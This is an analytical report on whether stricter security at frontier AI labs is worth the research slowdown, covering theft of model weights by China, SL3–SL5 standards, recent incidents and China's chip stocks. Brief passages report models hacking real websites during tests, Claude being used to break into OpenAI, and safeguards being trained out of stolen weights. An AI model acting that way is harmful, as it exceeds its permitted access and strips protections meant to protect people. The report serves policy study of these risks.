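Another reply is that frontier labs run short of chips before they run short of ideas. Experiments queue for compute, so a lab loses little if a researcher waits an hour for an approval while the chips work through the queue. Suppose research speed is proportional to staff productivity raised to the power of 0.3, with compute accounting for much of the rest. If security made staff 30% less productive, research would slow by only about 10%. With a power of 0.5, it would slow by 16%. These powers are illustrative, and nobody outside the labs knows the right ones.

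This reply doesn't apply to measures that restrict how labs use their chips. If the cap on outgoing data prevents labs from using chips at different sites in the same training run, labs that are short of compute suffer most. The speed argument is therefore stronger against the rules on sites and outgoing data than against paperwork.

Automating AI research could either increase or reduce how much security slows a lab. It could reduce the slowdown because, unlike human researchers, AI systems wouldn't quit over windowless rooms or need background checks in the usual sense. A lab would also need to give fewer people access to its secrets. In *Security Forecast*, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the number of employees with broad access to a leading lab's newest insights to fall from about 2,000 to 200 in 2027 and then to about 100, partly because AI would have taken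 over much of the work. The SL5 Standard suits this kind of lab best, since AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on the outer network without a person waiting for each one.

Automating AI research could also make security measures slow labs down more. The Apollo essay points out that a rule restricting researchers' use of the newest model slows them little when the model is a mediocre assistant, but a great deal when it does the research better than they do. The cap on outgoing data also limits AI researchers much more than human ones, since a lab with 10,000 agents running inside an enclave could not let them all write to the outside at once. Human review of code could become a bottleneck too, because agents write far more code than people can check.

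### Building the tools now and switching them on later

To limit the slowdown, Nevo proposes *optionality*, which means developing everything a lab would need for SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. Having the tools does not by itself slow a lab down. Nevo calls for a two- to three-year national effort in which government agencies would help harden labs' software, develop more secure AI hardware and work out how to screen staff without delaying hiring. The government would first build small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. These would test the technology and could house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to be dangerous or strategically important. Full-size facilities would come later.

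Brundage also argues that governments and philanthropists could fund security tools for all labs to use, so that each lab doesn't have to pay the full cost of inventing its own. Single sign-on, which lets employees log in once for everything, made companies safer and also saved employees time. Brundage's priorities are chips that protect large models in use and openly published software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also prioritizes hardware that protects weights. Such hardware could let labs sell AI for highly sensitive national security work, where today's protected computing isn't secure enough, and the revenue would offset some of the cost of security.

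Thiergart's SL5 Task Force bases its mission on the same idea. It wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months. Its draft standard therefore starts with buildings, chips and vetting, which a lab can't arrange on short notice.

Six months may be too optimistic. Dean reported polls of security professionals at workshops, who tended to think that SL5 would take more than six months and require top-priority government help. Dean's own forecast was that such an effort would take about 12 months to move the protection of weights from SL3 to SL5. The Task Force starts counting only when the buildings and chips are ready, so the figures don't contradict each other, but its promise relies heavily on preparation that labs may not do. Labs would also need to change their habits as well as their equipment. The Apollo essay describes how a security team that suddenly required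 everyone to use the SL5 system would soon be overwhelmed with messages from people who could no longer do their jobs. A lab could test how well its staff can work this way by putting one research team under the full rules for a few months, which would also produce the first real measurement of how much the rules slow research.

Timing is the larger weakness. The option is useful only if a lab uses it before it has a model that a foreign state would spend heavily to steal, since a lab can't take stolen weights back. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks SL5 will probably not be in place before AI automates AI research unless something changes. The standard notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, around the earliest date labs are supposed to be ready. A lab would most need to switch security on when its model had just begun to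 speed up its research, but the speed argument would also be most persuasive then, because the lab would have the most to lose by stopping to reorganize.

### A follower may slow down too

Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, contrary to the second premise, that the two countries advance independently. They read American developers' papers, study and copy the outputs of their models, and hire people who have worked with them. Alexander thinks most advances in either country quickly spread to the other or are stolen, and describes China's strategy as "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts being somewhat behind in models and tries to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. If so, an American slowdown also slows Chinese developers, because they have less to learn from.

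A small model shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the fraction by which security slows American research, and let *f* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American advances. If both countries would otherwise move at the same speed, then over *T* months the American lead shrinks by

s × (1 − f) × T

If stricter security slows American labs by 10% for a year and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American work, the American lead shrinks by 1.2 months. If half of Chinese progress depends on American work, the lead shrinks by 0.6 months. If all of it does, the lead doesn't shrink.

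Nobody knows *f*, and measurements of the Chinese lag can't settle it. The lag has not shrunk steadily since 2023, which is consistent with Chinese labs mostly following American ones, but also with both sides improving independently at about the same pace. Kimi K3's size suggests that some Chinese developers do more than copy, and CAISI's tests suggest that Chinese models do worse on problems their developers haven't seen before. *f* is probably well above zero and well below one.

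The objection also has limits. A follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy, so *f* falls as the lead shrinks, and an American slowdown does the most damage when the lead is already small. Automated research could lower *f* as well, because a Chinese lab with capable AI researchers would make more discoveries of its own. If only one American lab slows down, Chinese developers can still learn from the others, which keeps *f* high. The national lead changes little in that case because the other American labs are still ahead, but the lab that slowed down falls behind them.

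The follower objection also applies only to the lead in model quality. Customers tired of waiting for a late American model can switch to a Chinese one, whether or not its developer learned from American research. Securing model weights has little effect on the American lead in chips, but slower sales would eventually leave the labs with less money to buy chips.

### What Chinese labs pay, and what the delay buys

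Security probably burdens Chinese labs less at present. Many publish their weights, so they have no weights to protect. In 2025 Dean expected leading Chinese developers to invest little in security until 2026, both for this reason and because they were behind. Whatever security rules Beijing sets, the burden should grow as Chinese labs approach the frontier and have more worth keeping secret. In Dean's scenario, China fully secures its weights a few months before the US, because the government has gathered its AI work in one place and fears American sabotage. The scenario is a forecast for a fictional 2027, but it illustrates that the imbalance depends on China remaining behind.

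Whether a smaller lead is worse than a higher risk of theft depends on how much a lab's security lowers that risk. The people Brundage calls security doomers think it helps very little against a determined state, so a lab would lose months and still have its model stolen. This view is defensible, since RAND's experts disagreed about whether any system could stop the strongest attackers. The Apollo essay argues that security is worth having even if it fails against the best intelligence agencies. Those agencies have reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves, while criminals and terrorists would be much less careful with it. Security that stops only the weaker groups still reduces the number of people who get the model.

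Brundage replies that a lab can guard its weights very well while letting people use the model through a narrow, monitored channel, but that protecting most of its ideas would probably not be worth the burden. The speed argument is therefore much stronger against restricting conversations at a lab than against securing its servers. How much delay a lab should accept to protect its weights depends on what a thief could do with them.

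## The argument that theft forfeits the lead

The argument that competition with China calls for stricter security depends on four claims: China could steal an American lab's model weights, it would want to, the United States would lose much of its lead as a result, and better security would make the theft notably less likely. Strong evidence supports the first claim. The fourth is harder to establish, because a state that spends enough may get in whatever the lab does.

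### Who makes the argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness. Its chapter "Lock Down the Labs" is probably the best-known statement of the argument. Aschenbrenner thought labs might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by about 2027. A rival who copied such a model would immediately gain the results of years of American spending and research. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just as that research was about to speed up. China could then use the model for its own research and erase the American lead, even if it had been far behind.

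Aschenbrenner also answered the speed argument. He argued that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone loses ground to its American competitors, but the country does better if they all accept it, because keeping 90% of the research speed as a national edge is better than keeping 0% after China has stolen everything. This compares the best outcome of strict security with the worst outcome of lax security. Strict security can fail, and a lab with ordinary security does not instantly lose everything, so the choice is between a lower and a higher chance of theft. His second reply is stronger. He expected the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thought labs that had tightened security gradually would lose less time than labs starting from nothing.

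He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, but warned that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Two years later, the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones. A leak would explain the small gap, but so would distillation, published research and the Chinese developers' own work, and nobody has shown publicly that a leak was responsible.

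Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive when it published its 2024 report, compares the cost of stealing a model with the cost of training one. By RAND's figures, an OC4 operation costs at most about a twentieth of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra. The largest operation on RAND's scale would cost $1 billion, a twenty-fifth of Alexander's lower figure for the next big training run, $25 billion. Theft therefore becomes a better bargain as models get more expensive to train, unless security makes theft more expensive too.

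In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) used the argument to propose regulation. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of the riskiest ones would need government-audited data centers and staff with security clearances, and the law would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold relied on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy with ties to the federal government, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. The report also described a way to reconstruct the architecture of a small model from the power consumption of its hardware. As evidence of China's intent, Arnold cited a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, though that figure covers far more than AI.

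By 2026 the labs accepted much of this. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its safety roadmap that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it, so it started "moonshot" research projects on security. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its technology "as a matter of national importance". The labs and their critics now mostly disagree about how fast to move and who should pay.

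### What protects the weights today

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying this was "well below" what they need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

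Anthropic disputed the assessment, saying that RAND had no access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outside reviewer could miss both defenses and weaknesses. But it matters little for the first premise, because Anthropic had already published much the same conclusion about itself.

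According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic's current protections aim to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They follow AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard in Anthropic's own safety policy. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers. The report lists ten controls on the model weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for access. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

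A rating also depends on whom the lab counts as an insider. Labs keep weights on computers owned by cloud companies, and some of those companies' staff could reach the machines. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, challenged Anthropic on this point. After a brief exchange with the company, the author concluded that Anthropic treats cloud providers' employees as ordinary insiders, whom it has to defend against, and their executives as sophisticated insiders, whom it does not have to defend against.

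Labs can improve their security quickly when they decide to. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its new Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and stopped work on most new features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had finished by early summer. But in August the company still considered state attackers out of scope, so a few months of hard work had not brought it to SL4.

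The labs have also hired people who know how foreign spies work. According to another Financial Times investigation, summarized by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security, and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its staff, and told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. Former officials bring experience, but they cannot bring current secret intelligence. Rosen wants the government to share its classified threat assessments with the labs.

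The investigation followed several alarming cases, including one at OpenAI. TechSpot reported in October that an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Because a recording device captures conversations, the case is better evidence about the security of a lab's ideas, which leak most easily through people, than about the security of its weights.

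Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found that AI has removed much of the advantage in labor and tools that state-backed hackers had over individuals. If a few people with AI can do what once took ten, an SL3 defense, built to stop ten people, may no longer stop criminals, let alone a state.

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, Rao reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). A lab following SL3 puts separate controls around its weights, so a thief who gets through its first line of defense still can't reach them without defeating those controls. But the intrusion shows how few people an attacker now needs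 to get through the first line.

In April, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and ai.rud.is reports that the contractors accessed no weights. They could query the model but could not copy it, and weight security is meant to prevent such copying.

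None of these cases shows that an attacker could copy a frontier model. The main support for the first premise is the mismatch between the companies' defenses and attackers' capabilities. Both companies are at or below SL3, which RAND did not design to stop OC4 operations. According to Dean, attackers worldwide carry out more than 100 of those operations a year.

### Has it already happened?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a state stealing the weights of a frontier model from an American lab, but some people assume it has happened. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. According to Arnold, Gladstone thought Chinese intelligence probably already had access to weights and architectures. Both inferred theft from how easy it looked, without identifying a stolen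 model.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A state that got in would want to stay undetected and come back for the next model. A lab that discovered the theft would have commercial reasons not to announce it, and the government might ask it to keep silent during an investigation.

The lab might also fail to notice a theft. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says that Anthropic ran tests 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and that its models hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when problems at OpenAI led it to check its old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those exchanges went unfiltered for eleven months, and that the setting that turned off the filters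 also turned off the log that would have revealed the problem. Neither case was a theft, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both, but a company that can miss such problems for so long could also miss a careful spy.

A little arithmetic shows how much silence should reassure anyone. Let *p* be the chance someone would have given, before looking at the news, that a theft had taken place. Let *d* be the chance that the public would know about it by now. Given that nobody has reported one, the chance that it happened is

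p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Someone who started with a 20% estimate that such a theft had happened, and who thinks the public would hear of 30% of such thefts (*d* = 30%), should still put the chance at 15% after hearing of none. If *d* is 80%, the chance drops to 5%. These inputs are only illustrations, but nothing known about the labs' monitoring supports a *d* as high as 80%.

The lack of reported thefts counts against the more extreme claims. If China's AI companies had a stolen frontier model, they would benefit most by using it, but their best public models spent 2026 months behind the American ones. That fits poorly with nightly downloads of American models. It fits better with no theft, or with an intelligence agency having stolen a model and kept it for itself.

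### The *AI 2027* forecast

The most detailed forecast of a theft is the security supplement to *AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025. In it, Dean applied RAND's levels to weights and secrets separately, with a stricter test. To reach a level for weights, a lab must have a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of matching capacity who tries to steal a frontier model within two months. Dean then estimated when the leading companies in each country would have enough reason to invest in each level, and how long the work would take.

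In the resulting story, the leading American company reaches SL3 during 2026, when its models start to speed up AI research noticeably. China begins merging its AI companies into a national project around the middle of that year and steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. The US government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company improve its defenses.

Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security. One asked whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean reported strong consensus that one would, which he took as a sign that security was far too weak. Responses to another gave some support to the idea that even 200 closely watched employees could include a spy or someone acting under threat. For the scenario, he assumed that about 0.5% of staff with broad access were leaking to the other side,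 roughly the rate among the Manhattan Project's most important people. He assumed this would rise to 1% in 2026, or 20 people at a company with 2,000 such employees.

The polls support the general worry better than they support the date. People who attend workshops on AI security probably worry more about it than most of their profession, and the poll asked about any time before 2030. The early 2027 date came from the scenario's assumptions, which can now be compared with events.

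| What the forecast assumed for 2026 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading American labs reach SL3 for weights | OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below it |
| The best Chinese models trail by about six months | Most estimates made during the year fall between four and eleven months |
| Labs restrict the data leaving their data centers | Anthropic has introduced limits, with caveats it keeps secret |
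| China starts to merge its AI companies into one project | Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek released competing models |
| Chinese developers keep publishing their models | Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at its release, is Chinese |

The forecast did well on American security and on the lead in model quality. Its biggest miss so far is that it expected China to combine its AI work into a single national project. Such a project would have the chips to use a stolen model and could keep it secret. China instead has many competing companies, so an intelligence agency would have to decide which of them to give the model to, and every recipient could expose the operation. A theft in early 2027 therefore looks less likely than the scenario suggested, though the labs' defenses would not rule it out.

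### Would China want to, and what would it gain?

Matheny's price comparison suggests that any rational state would steal. Lohn thinks China is competing in a different race, for wide adoption of cheap models, which suggests it has less reason to steal. Even Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced of AGI's importance and so were not making their most extreme efforts. In RAND's terms, whether China wants American weights matters less than whether it wants them enough to make a lab one of its few top-priority targets.

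The incentive to steal weights has grown since, and Anthropic expects it to grow further as the company closes easier routes. Stricter customer verification and tougher defenses against distillation make theft more attractive by comparison, according to ai.rud.is. A lab that cracks down on distillation therefore needs better weight security too.

The labs also have models that nobody outside can use. The August risk report disclosed an internal Anthropic system called Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, so theft is the only way a Chinese developer could get it. In a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi thought its theft would be extremely bad. Model 2 is close to the kind of model Aschenbrenner feared losing, though it is only a step toward fully automated research.

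A third incentive appeared in December, when the National Security Agency, which handles American codebreaking, warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to widely used encryption, Faisal reported. Any intelligence agency would want those discoveries, even one with no interest in overtaking American AI companies. They make the labs better targets, but they don't make the weights the main target, because a method for breaking a code can fit in a document and may not be in the weights at all.

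A theft would destroy only part of the American lead. Copying the weights would let China match the quality of the stolen model, even one the lab had not released, but would not relieve its shortage of chips or give it the American labs' customers. To keep up afterward, China would have to improve the model faster than its American rivals improve theirs, or steal again a few months later.

Aschenbrenner anticipated the reply that the US could stay ahead even after a theft. He argued that the size of the remaining lead matters, because one or two years would leave time to make powerful AI safe, while one or two months would mean a race with no room for caution. The US lead in model quality is about half a year, so the US has less to lose than he assumed. But a shorter lead also leaves less time to spare, so someone who values the lead as time for safety should worry about theft at least as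 much as he did.

### If a determined state always gets in

The strongest spy agencies have broken into systems guarded far more carefully than any AI lab's weights. Aschenbrenner's own list includes the infiltration of an atomic weapons program that had no connection to the internet. If no lab can keep a determined state out, strict security may slow a lab down without protecting its weights.

One objection is that American labs should protect their lead by developing better models faster, since a thief always gets an older one. Aschenbrenner replied that this is too risky. He thought China might be able to build power plants and data centers faster than the US, and might skip safety precautions, in which case equal models could be enough for it to win. China's shortage of chips has so far made the worry about faster construction less pressing than he expected.

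Mark Zuckerberg drew the other conclusion in a 2024 open letter in favor of publishing weights. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that models fitting on a thumb drive are easy to steal. Keeping models closed, he said, would therefore leave a few big companies and foreign governments with the best AI, while startups and universities went without. His argument depends on theft being nearly certain. If theft is merely likely, publishing guarantees that adversaries get the model, and it also gives the model to criminals and poorer states that could not have stolen it. Frontier weights are also too large for a thief to copy onto a thumb drive unnoticed in a few minutes. Meta now keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that its other employees cannot enter, according to Constantin.

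Security can be useful even if a state can eventually get in, so both conclusions are too hasty. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. A successful theft then costs *c/q* on average. If an OC4 operation costs $10 million and works one time in ten, a stolen model costs $100 million, or half as much as training Gemini Ultra. If better security cuts the success rate to one in a hundred, the stolen model costs $1 billion, which is more than the cost of training a $200 million model but far less than that of a $25 billion one. Higher costs will not always deter a Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips to train the model itself, because money is not its main limit. But the extra attempts also occupy skilled hackers whom the state needs for other targets.

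The best argument for fatalism is that China can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and China makes ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. At 3% per attempt it falls to 26%, a large gain from a defense that is still far from perfect. With a hundred attempts at 3%, however, the chance rises to 95%, so the fatalists are right about a lab that stays a top target for years without improving its security. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, because the lab may learn from a failed attempt what to fix, or the thief may learn what to try next.

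Slowing a theft helps even if the theft succeeds, because models age. If the best Chinese model is eight months behind and a thief needs *D* months to get the weights out, the theft gains China at most 8 − *D* months of model quality. A limit on outgoing data sets a minimum for *D*. Copying two terabytes within Dean's two months takes about 390 kilobytes per second. A cap of 95 kilobytes per second would make the copying take eight months, by which time the model would be no better than what China already had. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes an early version of such limits and presents them as the control most specific to protecting weights.

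The calculation leaves out ways to steal the weights faster. A thief might carry them out on a drive, compress them at some loss of quality, or break into the system that enforces the cap. The lead also depends on which model is stolen, and a secret model like Model 2 might be more than eight months ahead. Still, a slow theft gives the lab more time to catch the thief.

A lab's security does not have to be perfect, as long as it improves faster than China increases its efforts to steal from the lab. Aschenbrenner used this point to argue against fatalism. He thought private companies could probably handle ordinary economic espionage but would need the government's help as Chinese efforts grew. A security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something close to a government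 project could bring its chances below 10 percent.

That estimate is one person's judgment, but it suggests that the fourth premise holds for the operations China runs routinely, and holds against an all-out effort only if the government does much of the security work. A lab acting alone, or a country whose weakest lab has the same model and poorer defenses, would get much less protection for the time it gives up.

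## What stolen weights are worth to a developer short of chips

Stolen weights are useful only to someone who can run them, and Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. How much the shortage matters depends on what the thief wants to do, which could take anywhere from a few dozen chips to several hundred thousand. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that could do the same arithmetic.

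### What a few hundred chips can do

To run a model, a thief has to fit all its weights into the chips' memory at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte model fills 25 of them, and every conversation takes up more memory. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a machine that joins 384 of its Ascend chips into one computer. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, that is about the right size for a model as large as DeepSeek V4, and 42 such machines could process about 6.9 trillion tokens a day with the Pro version, or about 160 billion per machine. Most of those tokens would be text the model reads, but even if it wrote only one in fifty, a single machine could keep 750 AI agents writing continuously at 50 tokens per second each. These figures come from a calculation rather than a test, and a stolen American model may be larger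 than DeepSeek's.

Chips that are poor for training are often good at running a trained model. When a model generates text, its chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. Somala pointed out in *Ban the H20* (2025) that the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the export controls, could generate up to 20% more tokens per second than an H100. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. Measured by arithmetic speed, they equal only about 224,000 H100s, so H100-equivalents understate how well China could run a stolen model.

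A cyber operation would need only a small part of such a stock. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Renting an H200, a somewhat better chip than the H100, cost about $4 an hour at the end of 2025, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). At that rate, a thousand runs would take about 21,000 chip-hours, or thirty chips working for a month, and probably fewer, because the $85 includes Anthropic's profit. A spy agency could get that many chips in one purchase. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggler in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. The number of chips needed is also falling. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that, among over 5,000 published language models, the size needed for a competitive test score had shrunk more than tenfold in a year.

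A thief can remove a model's safeguards by briefly training it on examples of complying with harmful requests, which takes a tiny share of the compute used to build it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the things the thief could then do with the model. China can already use its own models for these purposes, so it gains only as much as the stolen model improves on them. For a poorer state or a criminal group that obtained the weights, the gain would be the improvement over the best open-weight model.

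Studying the file also takes little compute, but Banerjee doubts that it would teach a rival much. The weights reveal the architecture and little else. The training data, the code and the record of what failed stay at the lab. But if the lab trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might get the model to repeat them. A thief could also look for ways to trick the model on a private copy, where nobody would log the attempts, and then use those tricks against the American companies and agencies that rely on it.

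Selling stolen weights takes no chips. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for them, but expects the market to be small, because only countries trying to build frontier AI would want them and because open-weight models a few months behind the frontier are free.

### Training on top of a stolen model

Stealing a model saves the thief much more than one training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went mostly to experiments and other groundwork. The thief benefits from all that spending, but only for the model it stole. To build the next one, it needs to run its own experiments, unless it also took the lab's know-how.

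The thief can also keep training the stolen model, for example on Chinese military or industrial data, or use it to write training text for smaller Chinese models. ChinaTalk's analysts assume that one H100 produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour, so writing a trillion tokens would occupy 1,700 chips for a month. Training a new model on that text takes more computing. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model of late 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* raises that by half on the suspicion that Chinese labs understate their compute. With 10,000 H200s, a developer could repeat the V3 run in 12 to 17 days. Frontier runs have grown a great deal since then, but several Chinese companies could manage a run of this size.

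Distillation through a lab's public service gets much of the same benefit, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that it spares Chinese developers' limited compute because the American lab's chips produce the text. A developer that uses a stolen copy has to supply the chips itself, but nobody can block its accounts or hide the model's reasoning from it, and it can learn from models the lab has never released.

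### What takes hundreds of thousands

A service for customers around the world needs the most chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of them, some 870,000, served its products to around a billion people, and a developer with stolen weights would need as many to match that service. ChinaTalk estimates that all of China's AI services together need about 431,000, including spare capacity for busy hours, so the developer would have to find about twice that number on top of it. OpenAI also planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026.

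Selling access to a stolen model is also a poor business. Banerjee expects the lab it was stolen from to release its best model and undercut the copy, since that lab has more chips and lower costs. Offering the copy publicly would also expose the theft, because the owner could have trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and could test the copy by typing it in.

A Chinese company could put a stolen model into the services it already runs, which would take few extra chips if the model needed no more computing power than the one it replaced. That would improve AI across the Chinese economy without the company having to compete for customers abroad, though the theft might still be discovered.

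Automated AI research needs many chips, both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments they propose. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that finding better algorithms takes compute because researchers have to try them out. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modeled a lab that suddenly had a thousand times as much research talent, with each AI as good as the best human researchers. In the model, the lab's progress sped up only 25 times because the extra researchers had to wait for chips. A thief with 10,000 chips could run plenty of AI researchers, but most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

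### How many chips China has

The most detailed public count of Chinese companies' chips is the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the chips they get from every source, as of early 2026.

| Where the chips come from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
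| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague at the newsletter independently estimated how many chips Chinese AI use requires and also arrived at 2.8 million. The match is less reassuring than it looks because the colleague assumed that a fifth of China's chips are in use at any moment. If the true share were a tenth, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were three tenths, it would be 1.9 million.

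Other estimates differ from this one mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips (660,000) and ChinaTalk's for rented ones brings the total to about 2.7 million.

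Smuggled chips are hard to count because nobody knows how many go undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% have been detected, which gives a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the compute in China at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled. Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

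Rented chips are the largest item in the table and the least useful to a thief, who would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's computers, often in a country friendly to the United States. The November 2026 US rule against such renting also requires a license for advanced chips going into data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

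China's own production won't change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most optimistic end of the estimate. The shortage is mainly of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has been using foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations) reached similar figures in late 2025. Even on assumptions that McGuire called very aggressive, Huawei would make 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

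American chips could add much more. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule on H200s would allow sales of up to about a million, with four times the computing power that China could manufacture in the year. McGuire had calculated that three million H200s would exceed anything China could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies ordered more than two million, but Beijing held most of them back because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that in July Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

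By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those 600,000 chips would increase the stock inside China by about a third, so Beijing's decision could matter more over the next year than all the chips Huawei makes with Chinese memory.

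### How long a stolen lead would last

An example shows how a chip shortage limits the value of stolen weights. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the starting gap of seven months, which is how far Chinese models have trailed US models on average since 2023. China keeps that gap from widening by following US developers.

Suppose a Chinese developer steals the best American model and closes the gap overnight. It now has nobody to follow and has to advance on its own chips. If *k* is its pace as a share of the leader's, the gap after *t* months is

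gap = (1 − k) × t

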